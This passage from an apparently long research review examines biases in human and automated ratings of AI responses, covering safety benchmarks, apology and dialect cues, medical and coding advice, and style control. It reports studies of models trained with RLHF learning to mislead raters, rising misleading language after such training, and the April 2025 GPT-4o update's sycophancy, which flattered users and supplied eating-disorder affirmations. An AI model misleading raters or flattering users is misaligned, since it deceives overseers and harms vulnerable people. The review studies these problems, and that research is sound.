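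Other evaluators ask whether a response fulfils an unsafe request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests that developers might want a model to refuse. A response counts as fulfilment if it has substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. A response that begins with "Sure" and then offers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

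A response can fulfil a request without being harmful. One of the 440 requests, in a category for legal advice, is for a lease on a house in New Jersey. A model that drafts the lease fulfils the request, but few people would call the result dangerous. Xie and colleagues expect developers to ignore categories they consider acceptable.

A third approach is to ask which of two responses is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked trained annotators this question and let them declare a tie if the responses were very similar. But the instructions encouraged annotators to pick the higher-quality response when both were equally safe. If both responses refuse a request and one is better written, an annotator who follows the instructions will record the better-written one as safer, so the label can't be read as a judgment of harm alone.

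### Cues that can stand in for harm

It can take expert knowledge to tell whether a response would help someone do damage. Raters without that knowledge, or without time to read closely, may rely on features that often accompany safe or unsafe responses.

An apology is one such feature, because models have often apologised when they refused. Li, Wang and colleagues' *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. An automated judge labelled most of the responses, but in a test its apology labels matched human labels 97% of the time.

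The change makes a missing apology much weaker evidence that a response fulfils an unsafe request. Suppose that 1% of responses that fulfil such a request contain an apology (an invented figure). If 90% of refusals contain one, fulfilling responses are about ten times as likely as refusals to lack an apology (99% against 10%). A rater who starts at even odds should then be 91% sure that a response without an apology fulfils the request. If only 2% of refusals contain one, the figures are 99% and 98%, and the rater should stay close to even odds. A rater who still expects refusals to contain an apology could mistake a firm refusal for a less safe response.

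Models also differ in how often they apologise when refusing. In the same study, the language model Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%. Raters who associate apologies with safety could favour the larger model even when both refuse equally well.

Disclaimers can mislead raters in a similar way. A response that begins "This is dangerous and I don't recommend it" still contains the instructions that follow, though the warning may be good advice. A warning can reduce harm if it tells a reader about a risk they hadn't considered, but it does little when the reader already intends to cause harm.

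Alarming words are a poor guide to whether a response is harmful, partly because refusals often contain them. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals cited the harm, illegality or wrongness of the request as a reason for refusing. A refusal to discuss poisoning may therefore contain "lethal" and "illegal", and a rater who skims for such words could flag it as harmful. Similarly, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that automated classifiers can learn to treat the names of identity groups as signs of toxicity if those names appear unusually often in abusive training examples.

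Dialect, polish and length may also affect how harmful a response seems. Unfamiliar slang can sound hostile to raters who don't know the dialect, and calm, professional prose can make bad advice look responsible. Length could raise or lower harmfulness ratings, because a longer response has room for more dangerous detail and for more warnings.

### Shifted thresholds and weaker discrimination

A misleading cue can cause two kinds of error, which psychologists separate with signal detection theory. In this theory, a rater perceives some level of harm in each response and flags the response if that level exceeds a threshold. A cue might make every response seem less harmful, which has the same effect as raising the threshold, or it might make harmful and safe responses harder to tell apart.

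Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful. Perceived harm is normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for safe responses and 2 for harmful ones. Raters flag any response above 1. They catch 42 harmful responses, miss 8, and wrongly flag 151 safe ones, so they flag 19.3% of all responses.

Suppose that a fluent tone lowers the perceived harm of every response by 0.5. Raters then flag only 9.8% of responses, and misses rise from 8 to 15, although the responses are no less harmful. The table also shows the case where the tone affects only harmful responses, perhaps because safe ones contain nothing alarming to soften.

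| | No effect of tone | All responses seem less harmful | Only harmful responses seem less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived harm, safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average perceived harm, harmful | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful responses missed | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Safe responses flagged | 151 | 63 | 151 |
| Share of all responses flagged | 19.3% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

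The measure of discrimination is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful responses that raters flag, $F$ is the share of safe responses they flag, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The height of the threshold above the average safe response is $-\Phi^{-1}(F)$. It is 1 in the first and last cases and 1.5 in the middle one.

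The share of flagged responses can therefore be a bad measure of danger. If one model writes fluently and another doesn't, raters could flag the fluent model's responses about half as often, even though both models produce 50 harmful responses per 1,000. In the last case, the share barely changes even though raters miss nearly twice as many harmful responses.

An auditor who checked only the flagged responses would also miss the problem, and would think the raters had become more accurate. Without the effect of tone, 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful. When tone makes all responses seem less harmful, the share rises to 35%, because raters flag far fewer safe ones.

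If the threshold has risen by a known amount, lowering it by the same amount restores the original results. Weaker discrimination is harder to fix. To catch 42 harmful responses again in the last case, raters would have to lower their threshold to 0.5, and they would then flag 293 safe responses instead of 151.

With these numbers, a rater comparing a harmful response with a safe one picks the safe one 92% of the time if both or neither are fluent, because an equal shift to both cancels out. If only the harmful one is fluent, the figure drops to 86%.

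### Dialect and offensiveness

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the effect of dialect on human ratings, though of tweets rather than model outputs. The study used 1,351 tweets, some in African American English. Crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether anyone could find it offensive.

One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw each tweet's dialect, which a program had estimated from its words. Their instructions encouraged them to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group considered the author's likely race directly. Five people per group judged each tweet, and nobody was in more than one group. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

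| What raters considered | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 0.5 and "yes" is 1, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. For "offensive to the rater", only the information about race made a reliable difference.

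The words stayed the same, so the extra information changed how raters interpreted them. That can be reasonable, because a term that would be an insult from a stranger may be an ordinary greeting within a community. The dialect therefore affects how strongly the term indicates hostility.

But the experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings were more accurate, because it had no independent measure of offensiveness. Raters may have become better at recognising harmless tweets, or they may have become less willing to call any tweet in the dialect offensive, even a hostile one. Sap and colleagues also note that people may have avoided harsh ratings so they wouldn't seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters described themselves as white.

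An automated system can acquire such habits through training. In one existing dataset, the researchers found a correlation of 0.42 between signs of African American English and the label "offensive". Among tweets that the original raters had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on the dataset's labels marked 46.3% of those in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These errors are in addition to any bias in the labels themselves.

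*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters' attitudes to free speech, racism and the harms of hate speech were also associated with how they rated anti-Black language. According to a summary of the results in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

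A higher threshold alone can't explain both results, since raters would then flag both kinds of text less often. If anti-Black language is usually more harmful than African American English, these raters were worse at telling harmful text from harmless. Stricter standards would help them catch more anti-Black language, but they would also flag more harmless tweets.

It is less clear how raters should use information about dialect when they judge AI outputs. A language model can write in African American English without belonging to any community that speaks it. A reader might reasonably find a phrase friendly when a member of that community uses it but mocking when a chatbot does.

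### Disagreement between crowds and experts

Aroyo and colleagues collected human safety ratings of real chatbot replies but did not vary the replies' style. All 104 raters whose work passed the quality checks judged the same 350 conversations. Trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for such evaluations, also labelled the conversations.

The crowd's majority verdict differed from the experts' label for 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes by individual raters would not normally produce such a lopsided result when 104 opinions are pooled.

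The sampling plan suggests that the experts labelled about half of the conversations unsafe. If so, the crowd majority flagged 40% of the conversations the experts called unsafe and 8% of the others. A rough signal detection analysis then gives a $d'$ of about 1.2 and a threshold about 1.4 standard deviations above the average safe conversation. The midpoint between the average safe and unsafe conversations is about 0.6, so the crowd seems to have been reluctant to say "unsafe" as well as imperfect at telling the two groups apart.

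Part of that reluctance comes from majority voting. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters call unsafe still counts as safe. Individual raters said "unsafe" in 33% of their judgments, but many of those votes were in the minority.

The experts may also have applied company rules more strictly than members of the public. A crowdworker might see nothing wrong with a chatbot giving an opinion on a politician. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately recruited raters of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, and they warn against treating every difference of opinion as an error. The experts' label is better evidence of whether a reply breaks the rules than of whether it would harm someone.

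Short review times may also have contributed. Raters took a median of two minutes to read each conversation and answer all 16 safety questions. They could have missed violations that needed closer attention, just as crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in assertive answers. But researchers can't tell from the data whether a confident or polished reply made such misses more likely, because that would require ratings of the same content in different styles.

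### Responses that only look like help

Raters can agree more closely when the question is narrower. Six *SORRY-Bench* researchers labelled 7,040 responses as fulfilment or refusal, and judged 30.4% to be fulfilment. On 100 responses that all six labelled, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.905, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

That agreement is impressive because the responses could be misleading. After the researchers reworded some of the requests, some responses contained bulleted lists that looked helpful but did not resolve the request. Others only repeated the request or made no sense. All of these count as refusals, even though none explicitly declined the request.

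Labeling took longer when the responses were harder to interpret. The researchers estimated that each person spent about two hours labeling responses to the original requests and five hours labeling the same number of responses to the altered ones, or roughly 12 and 31 seconds per response.

A program that matched keywords agreed with the human labels at a kappa of only 0.37, while GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, reached 0.79. Someone who relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry" would therefore get many labels wrong.

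The human labels don't show how well ordinary raters would resist these cues. The labellers had helped design the benchmark and knew to ignore disclaimers. Crowdworkers given the vaguer instruction to mark "unsafe responses" might give a warning more weight. Xie and colleagues did not test this or report how often a misleading list fooled a labeller.

### How people react to refusals

A refusal's wording affects how much users like it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to play the role of a chatbot user and rate eight responses each. The requests looked harmless, but participants learned a good or bad motive for each one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might want them for a light-hearted book or to offend people.

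GPT-4o had written responses in five styles:

| Style | What the response did |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declined without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason |
| Redirection | Declined but offered related information |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information, with no specific help and no open refusal |
| Full compliance | Answered the request completely |

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. They liked partial compliance second best. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did, compared with full compliance.

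Zheng and colleagues find it concerning that participants reacted well to compliance even when the user they were playing had a bad motive. But the researchers had screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful, so participants were approving of content such as a list of classic jokes, not dangerous instructions. Their reaction also fits the role they were playing, since a user with a bad motive has good reason to be satisfied when the model helps.

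The style of a response predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for motive, which had very little influence. The strongest predictor of participants' ratings was whether the response matched their expectations, but they reported this after reading the response, so some may have said it matched because they liked it.

The study is therefore indirect evidence about harm ratings. It shows that people can judge the ethics of a response partly by how it treats the user. A safety rater who does the same might prefer a gentle refusal to a blunt one, even though neither gives dangerous help. This preference would resemble the Arena voters' dislike of refusals, but safety raters have different instructions and may not share that dislike.

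Partially compliant responses are also hard to label. They are deliberately vague but appear cooperative to the user, so a rater asked whether one fulfilled the request could mistake it for real help, as with the useless lists in *SORRY-Bench*. Such a response should count as a refusal under that benchmark's definition if it gives no substantial assistance.

A preference for gentler refusals sometimes reflects a real difference in harm rather than a bias. Li and colleagues point out that a moralising refusal may shame someone who has asked about self-harm, and about 40% of refusals in that category presented the request as wrong. If a cold refusal leaves a distressed person worse off, its tone is part of the harm. When the user wants to hurt others, tone matters much less than whether the response gives usable help.

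### Effects found in automated judges

The strongest known effect of an apology is on language models acting as judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 of them on responses about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, the judges compared two responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. Both were equally safe or unsafe, so the correct answer was a tie.

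The apology shifted the judges' preferences by up to 98%, measured as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the apologetic version minus the share in which it chose the other. GPT-4 Turbo showed the largest effect. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R usually preferred the version without the apology.

The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Nobody showed the altered pairs to human raters, who might have noticed that the rest of the text was the same.

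The effect was much smaller when judges compared responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These responses also differed in other ways, so the judges had something else to base their choices on.

Length had less influence than the researchers expected. When a model reworded a response at greater length with the same meaning, several judges preferred the shorter version. In comparisons between different models, the added length changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. A false claim of authority, such as an invented source, usually made judges less favourable towards a response or had no effect.

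The judges agreed with the human annotators 62% to 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from different instructions, since the judges had to declare a tie if two responses were equally safe, while the annotators were encouraged to choose the better one. Even with high agreement, the judges and annotators could both be relying on apologies if most safe responses in a dataset contain one.

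Reward models score refusals differently from people. Zheng and colleagues tested five of these models, along with GPT-4o as a judge. The models often gave partial compliance the lowest score, although people preferred it to the other ways of withholding help. When the user's motive was bad, several models ranked direct refusals highest. That may be reasonable for safety, but it makes their scores a poor substitute for asking users how a refusal feels.

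### What the evidence leaves untested

None of these studies changed a response's fluency or length and then asked people how harmful it was. The table separates the tests on people from those on automated systems.

| Cue | Tests with people | Tests with automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Direct test of offensiveness, but on tweets (Sap and colleagues) | Classifiers reproduced bias in human labels (Sap and colleagues) |
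| Style of refusal | Indirect, from users' ratings of satisfaction and ethics (Zheng and colleagues) | Reward models often disliked partial compliance (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Apology | No test | Large effect on near-identical pairs, smaller effect otherwise (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) |
| Length | No test | Little effect on comparisons between models (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) |
| Fluency or polish | No test | No test |

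Evidence from accuracy ratings applies to some harms better than others. If a confident tone makes people miss false claims, it should also make them miss misinformation, one of the harms Aroyo and colleagues' raters looked for. A confident tone may matter less for insults or threats, which readers can recognise without checking facts. Polite wording could still disguise contempt, but that is a different effect from making a false claim sound true.

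A direct test would use harmful and safe responses, each written in a plain and a polished style, with different raters seeing the two versions and flagging the responses they consider harmful. Experts would need to confirm that both versions are equally dangerous. Researchers could then calculate the threshold and $d'$ for each style and see which differs between them.

If polish lowered perceived harm by 0.5, as in the invented example, the study would need about 120 independent judgments of harmful responses and 180 of safe ones in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting both changes. Those numbers are modest, but harmful responses may be hard to collect. If only 5% of a model's responses were harmful, researchers would have to examine about 2,400 to find 120.

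## Ratings of advice in which a missed error does harm

A response can hurt someone even if a safety rater would flag nothing in it. For example, a chatbot might give a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine in calm, clear prose. The wrong number is the only dangerous part of that reply, so a rater who doesn't notice it won't see the harm either.

Researchers have studied ratings of high-stakes advice mostly in medicine and programming. They usually compared answers from people with answers from a model, so the style differed, but nobody varied the style while keeping the content fixed. The studies are therefore better evidence of how often raters accept wrong answers than of why they do.

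### Doctors and chatbots on a forum

In the best-known medical comparison, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified doctors had volunteered to answer on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT in the first weeks after its release. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told who had written which. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'.

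The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. When the researchers kept only the doctors' answers that were longer than the median, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and when they kept only the longest quarter, it fell to 62.0%. As with the lawyers' ratings, raters may have liked the length itself or what the extra words contained. For example, one person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor replied that they would probably be fine and told them to flush the eye and, if they wished, call Poison Control. The chatbot usefully explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and which symptoms needed urgent care, but it left out Poison Control.

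Warmth may also have influenced the evaluators' preferences. For a question about a head injury, all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy, even though they gave the doctor's answer a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5).

The study had no answer key. Evaluators could consider accuracy but didn't assess it separately, so the results can't show how many errors they missed. The evaluators were also coauthors, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy.

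Later studies using similar questions found the same preference. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large sample of online participants rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality, empathy and trust. Those answers contained more validation and praise for seeking help, but also more medical information, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of manner from that of substance. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians got more negative ratings than the models' answers in nine of ten areas, all but references. However, a volunteer's brief forum reply is easy to outperform, and doing so doesn't show that an answer is safe.

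### Inaccurate medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. The journal *NEJM AI* later published the study as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). Four physicians labelled the AI answers for accuracy, judging whether each was accurate with a "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

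In the main experiment, 96 online participants imagined themselves as the patient and each rated ten answers without knowing their source. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
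| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Average length in words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 |

Participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 95% of the high-accuracy ones as valid. A verdict of "valid" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 as evidence that an AI answer is accurate, which would raise a 50% probability of accuracy to 52%.

Length can't explain why participants liked the AI answers, which were slightly shorter than the doctors'. Scores on a standard readability formula didn't reliably differ. But participants said they understood the AI answers better, including the inaccurate ones. That feeling of ease is closer to processing fluency than a formula based on word and sentence length is. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no and explained in clipped, technical sentences that the air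 usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI answered in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

A "low accuracy" answer wasn't necessarily false, since three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put it in that group. The labels may also have been too harsh. Three of the physicians who supplied the labels also scored the doctors' answers, knowing the source of each, and rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no reliable difference. If some of the "low accuracy" answers were acceptable, participants were right to accept them.

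*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a physician-led review of 888 answers from four publicly available chatbots to 222 questions. Depending on the chatbot, reviewers judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. The lowest rate amounts to about 11 unsafe answers out of 222. If lay raters treated unsafe answers the way Shekar and colleagues' participants treated inaccurate ones, they would catch one or two of the 11 and wrongly reject about ten of the safe answers. This is an extrapolation, and unsafe answers might be easier to spot than merely inaccurate ones.

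### Wrong answers about code

Programming answers should be easier to rate, because a rater can run the code instead of judging how the explanation reads. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of them and redundant, irrelevant or excess material in 77%. The model was GPT-3.5, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

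Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones for some of these questions. They worked from a list of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes in total and got through about five questions on average. They could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

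Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. However, 62.5% of ChatGPT's answers on the list were wrong, so someone who chose at random would also have picked mostly wrong ones. Participants made 56 comparisons and preferred ChatGPT in only about 20 of them. With so few choices, the gap between 62.5% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

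On average, participants still rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 versus 3.21 out of 5), and they found the human answers more useful.

The researchers gave both answers the same font and code formatting, but the wording and length still differed, and participants recognised ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time. Asked why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no reliable link between expertise in a topic and missed errors. The choice-blindness experiment gives reason to doubt participants' accounts of why they missed errors.

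In a larger comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human programmers did, but it didn't use reliably more words expressing certainty. Its answers may have sounded assertive partly because they left out the doubts a person would have mentioned.

### How training weakens a cue

These studies compare existing answers, but developers also train models on ratings, which changes the answers that later raters see. If raters reward a feature in right and wrong answers alike, training makes that feature weaker evidence that an answer is right, as in the earlier example of the word "sure".

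Suppose that 60% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones quote some supporting evidence (invented figures). A quotation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a rater who starts at even odds should be 75% sure that an answer with one is right. Now a developer trains the model with RLHF. The best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

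$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities before and after training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If a quotation adds $w$ to the reward of right and wrong answers alike, and nothing else about the answers affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of a quotation by $k = e^{w/\beta}$ in both groups. With a $k$ of 16, the odds rise from 1.5 to 24 among right answers and from 0.25 to 4 among wrong ones.

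| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a quotation | 60% | 96% |
| Wrong answers with a quotation | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a quotation | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an answer with a quotation is right | 75% | 55% |
| Chance that an answer without one is right | 33% | 17% |

A rater who keeps the old rule is still 75% sure that an answer with a quotation is right, but should be only 55% sure. A missing quotation is now a stronger sign that an answer is wrong, but if half the answers are right, only 12% of all answers lack a quotation, compared with 60% before.

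The result depends on raters rewarding fabricated quotations as much as real ones. If raters checked each quotation and rewarded only those that supported the answer, training would not reinforce fabricated ones, and quotations could remain a useful sign.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar argument about confident assertion, but it is conceptual and comes with no new measurements.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect score for user satisfaction, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Weasel words are vague rather than confident, so the change doesn't seem to be only towards more confident language. The satisfaction scores may come from an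 automated evaluator, which would make them weak evidence about human raters.

### A disputed experiment on training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with human raters, who judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers were shown a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers had an answer key for the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

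| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error before | Rater error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so approval rose mostly for incorrect outputs. In the first setting, raters ended up less accurate than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

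Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually likely to produce a model that exploits its reward. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They add in their LessWrong version that they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

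People approved wrong outputs more often after this training, which shows, despite the bugs, that some outputs can mislead experienced raters who are short of time. But because of the bugs, the experiment is no longer convincing evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. The argument about weakening cues doesn't depend on the experiment, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

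### Personal advice and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but quickly withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

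The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Analyses of other preference data had also found that feedback can favour agreeable responses.

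Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. The company decided the users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' impressions.

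The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers' unease about tone was informative because the excessively agreeable tone was part of the fault. In other cases, tone distracts raters from the property they should be judging. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

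A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading advice doesn't yet know how it will turn out. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If the model encourages someone to quit a job, they may be delighted with the answer and regret quitting a month later, but their rating will still be positive.

A user also sees only one side of a dispute. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models validated both sides of moral conflicts, depending on whose perspective they were given. If a model tells each of two quarrelling friends that they are right, its support is as likely for a friend who is wrong as for one who is right (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should change neither friend's mind. Each could still rate the answer highly, and only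 someone who saw both conversations would notice the problem.

In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI was reporting on its own mistake. It published no figures for the test results and presented its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The account shows that users can give favourable ratings to a release that OpenAI considered unsafe to keep, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the new feedback signal.

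### Experts, checks and time

Raters don't always prefer longer, more polished answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about drug treatment. The physicians outperformed ChatGPT, although their answers had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. The three evaluators, whom the researchers classed as a beginner, an advanced rater and an expert, recognised ChatGPT's answers 69, 70 and 70 times out of 70. They may therefore have marked answers down for coming from a chatbot, as Shekar and colleagues' physicians may have done. Two other investigators looked for errors but picked out only those they judged most important, so the study doesn't give a rate of missed errors.

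Length also made no clear difference to accuracy scores in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), in which three raters scored each response on diabetes counselling. An extra 100 words was associated with a change of 0.01 points in the accuracy score of the model's responses (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.16) and almost no change for the clinicians'. Longer responses from clinicians scored lower for empathy, by 0.24 points per 100 words. These figures compare longer and shorter responses from the same source, so they don't rule out that the model's typical length or style helped it against the clinicians.

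Sometimes people are right to prefer the chatbot. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots' answers about weight-loss surgery scored higher than experts' answers for accuracy and completeness, and fewer were misleading or potentially harmful. The researchers had chosen general questions they expected chatbots to answer well. On such questions, a patient who prefers the chatbot's answer because it is thorough may also get the more accurate one.

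Being able to check an answer helps only if the check is quick enough and tests the right thing. Kabir and colleagues observed that programmers often missed errors when finding them meant running the code or reading long documentation. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters who judged programs could run them, and they were wrong less often than raters who judged answers about a passage, both before and after the model's training. But their error rate rose by 14 points after that training. They usually relied on a few simple tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

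Doctors who edit an answer before a patient sees it have a reason to read more closely than someone who only has to choose the better answer. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised model-written answers to patients' questions. They generally found the answers well written, complete and accurate, but they corrected errors and cut text they considered too long and likely to confuse patients. But an edit doesn't always mean the original was wrong. One doctor changed a few timelines and explained that these vary from doctor to doctor.

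## Ways to reduce or correct the bias

The most obvious remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more of them, but this works only for random error. Suppose $n$ raters each score a response once, their scores scatter by $\tau$ points, and their average bias is $b$. If their errors are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of their mean score $\bar{x}$ is

$$E\big[(\bar{x} - q)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

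where $q$ is the score the response deserves. Raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. With a bias of 5 points, as in the earlier example, no number of raters gets the typical error (the square root of this sum) below 5.

A more varied pool of raters helps if people are biased in different directions. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred prose to lists. If such tastes carried over to judgments of accuracy, recruiting more people who like prose would bring the average bias closer to zero, but recruiting more people at random would not.

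In pairwise comparisons, adding more votes can make the result worse. When Yang and colleagues paired an excellent legal output with a longer, weaker one, lawyers chose the excellent output only 43.7% of the time. If each lawyer independently had a 43.7% chance of choosing the excellent output in a given pair, a majority of 101 lawyers would choose it only about 10% of the time.

### Style control

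Analysts who can't remove a bias from the votes may still be able to estimate it and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that launched Chatbot Arena, does this by adding style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are length in tokens (words or parts of words) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that their coefficients are comparable.

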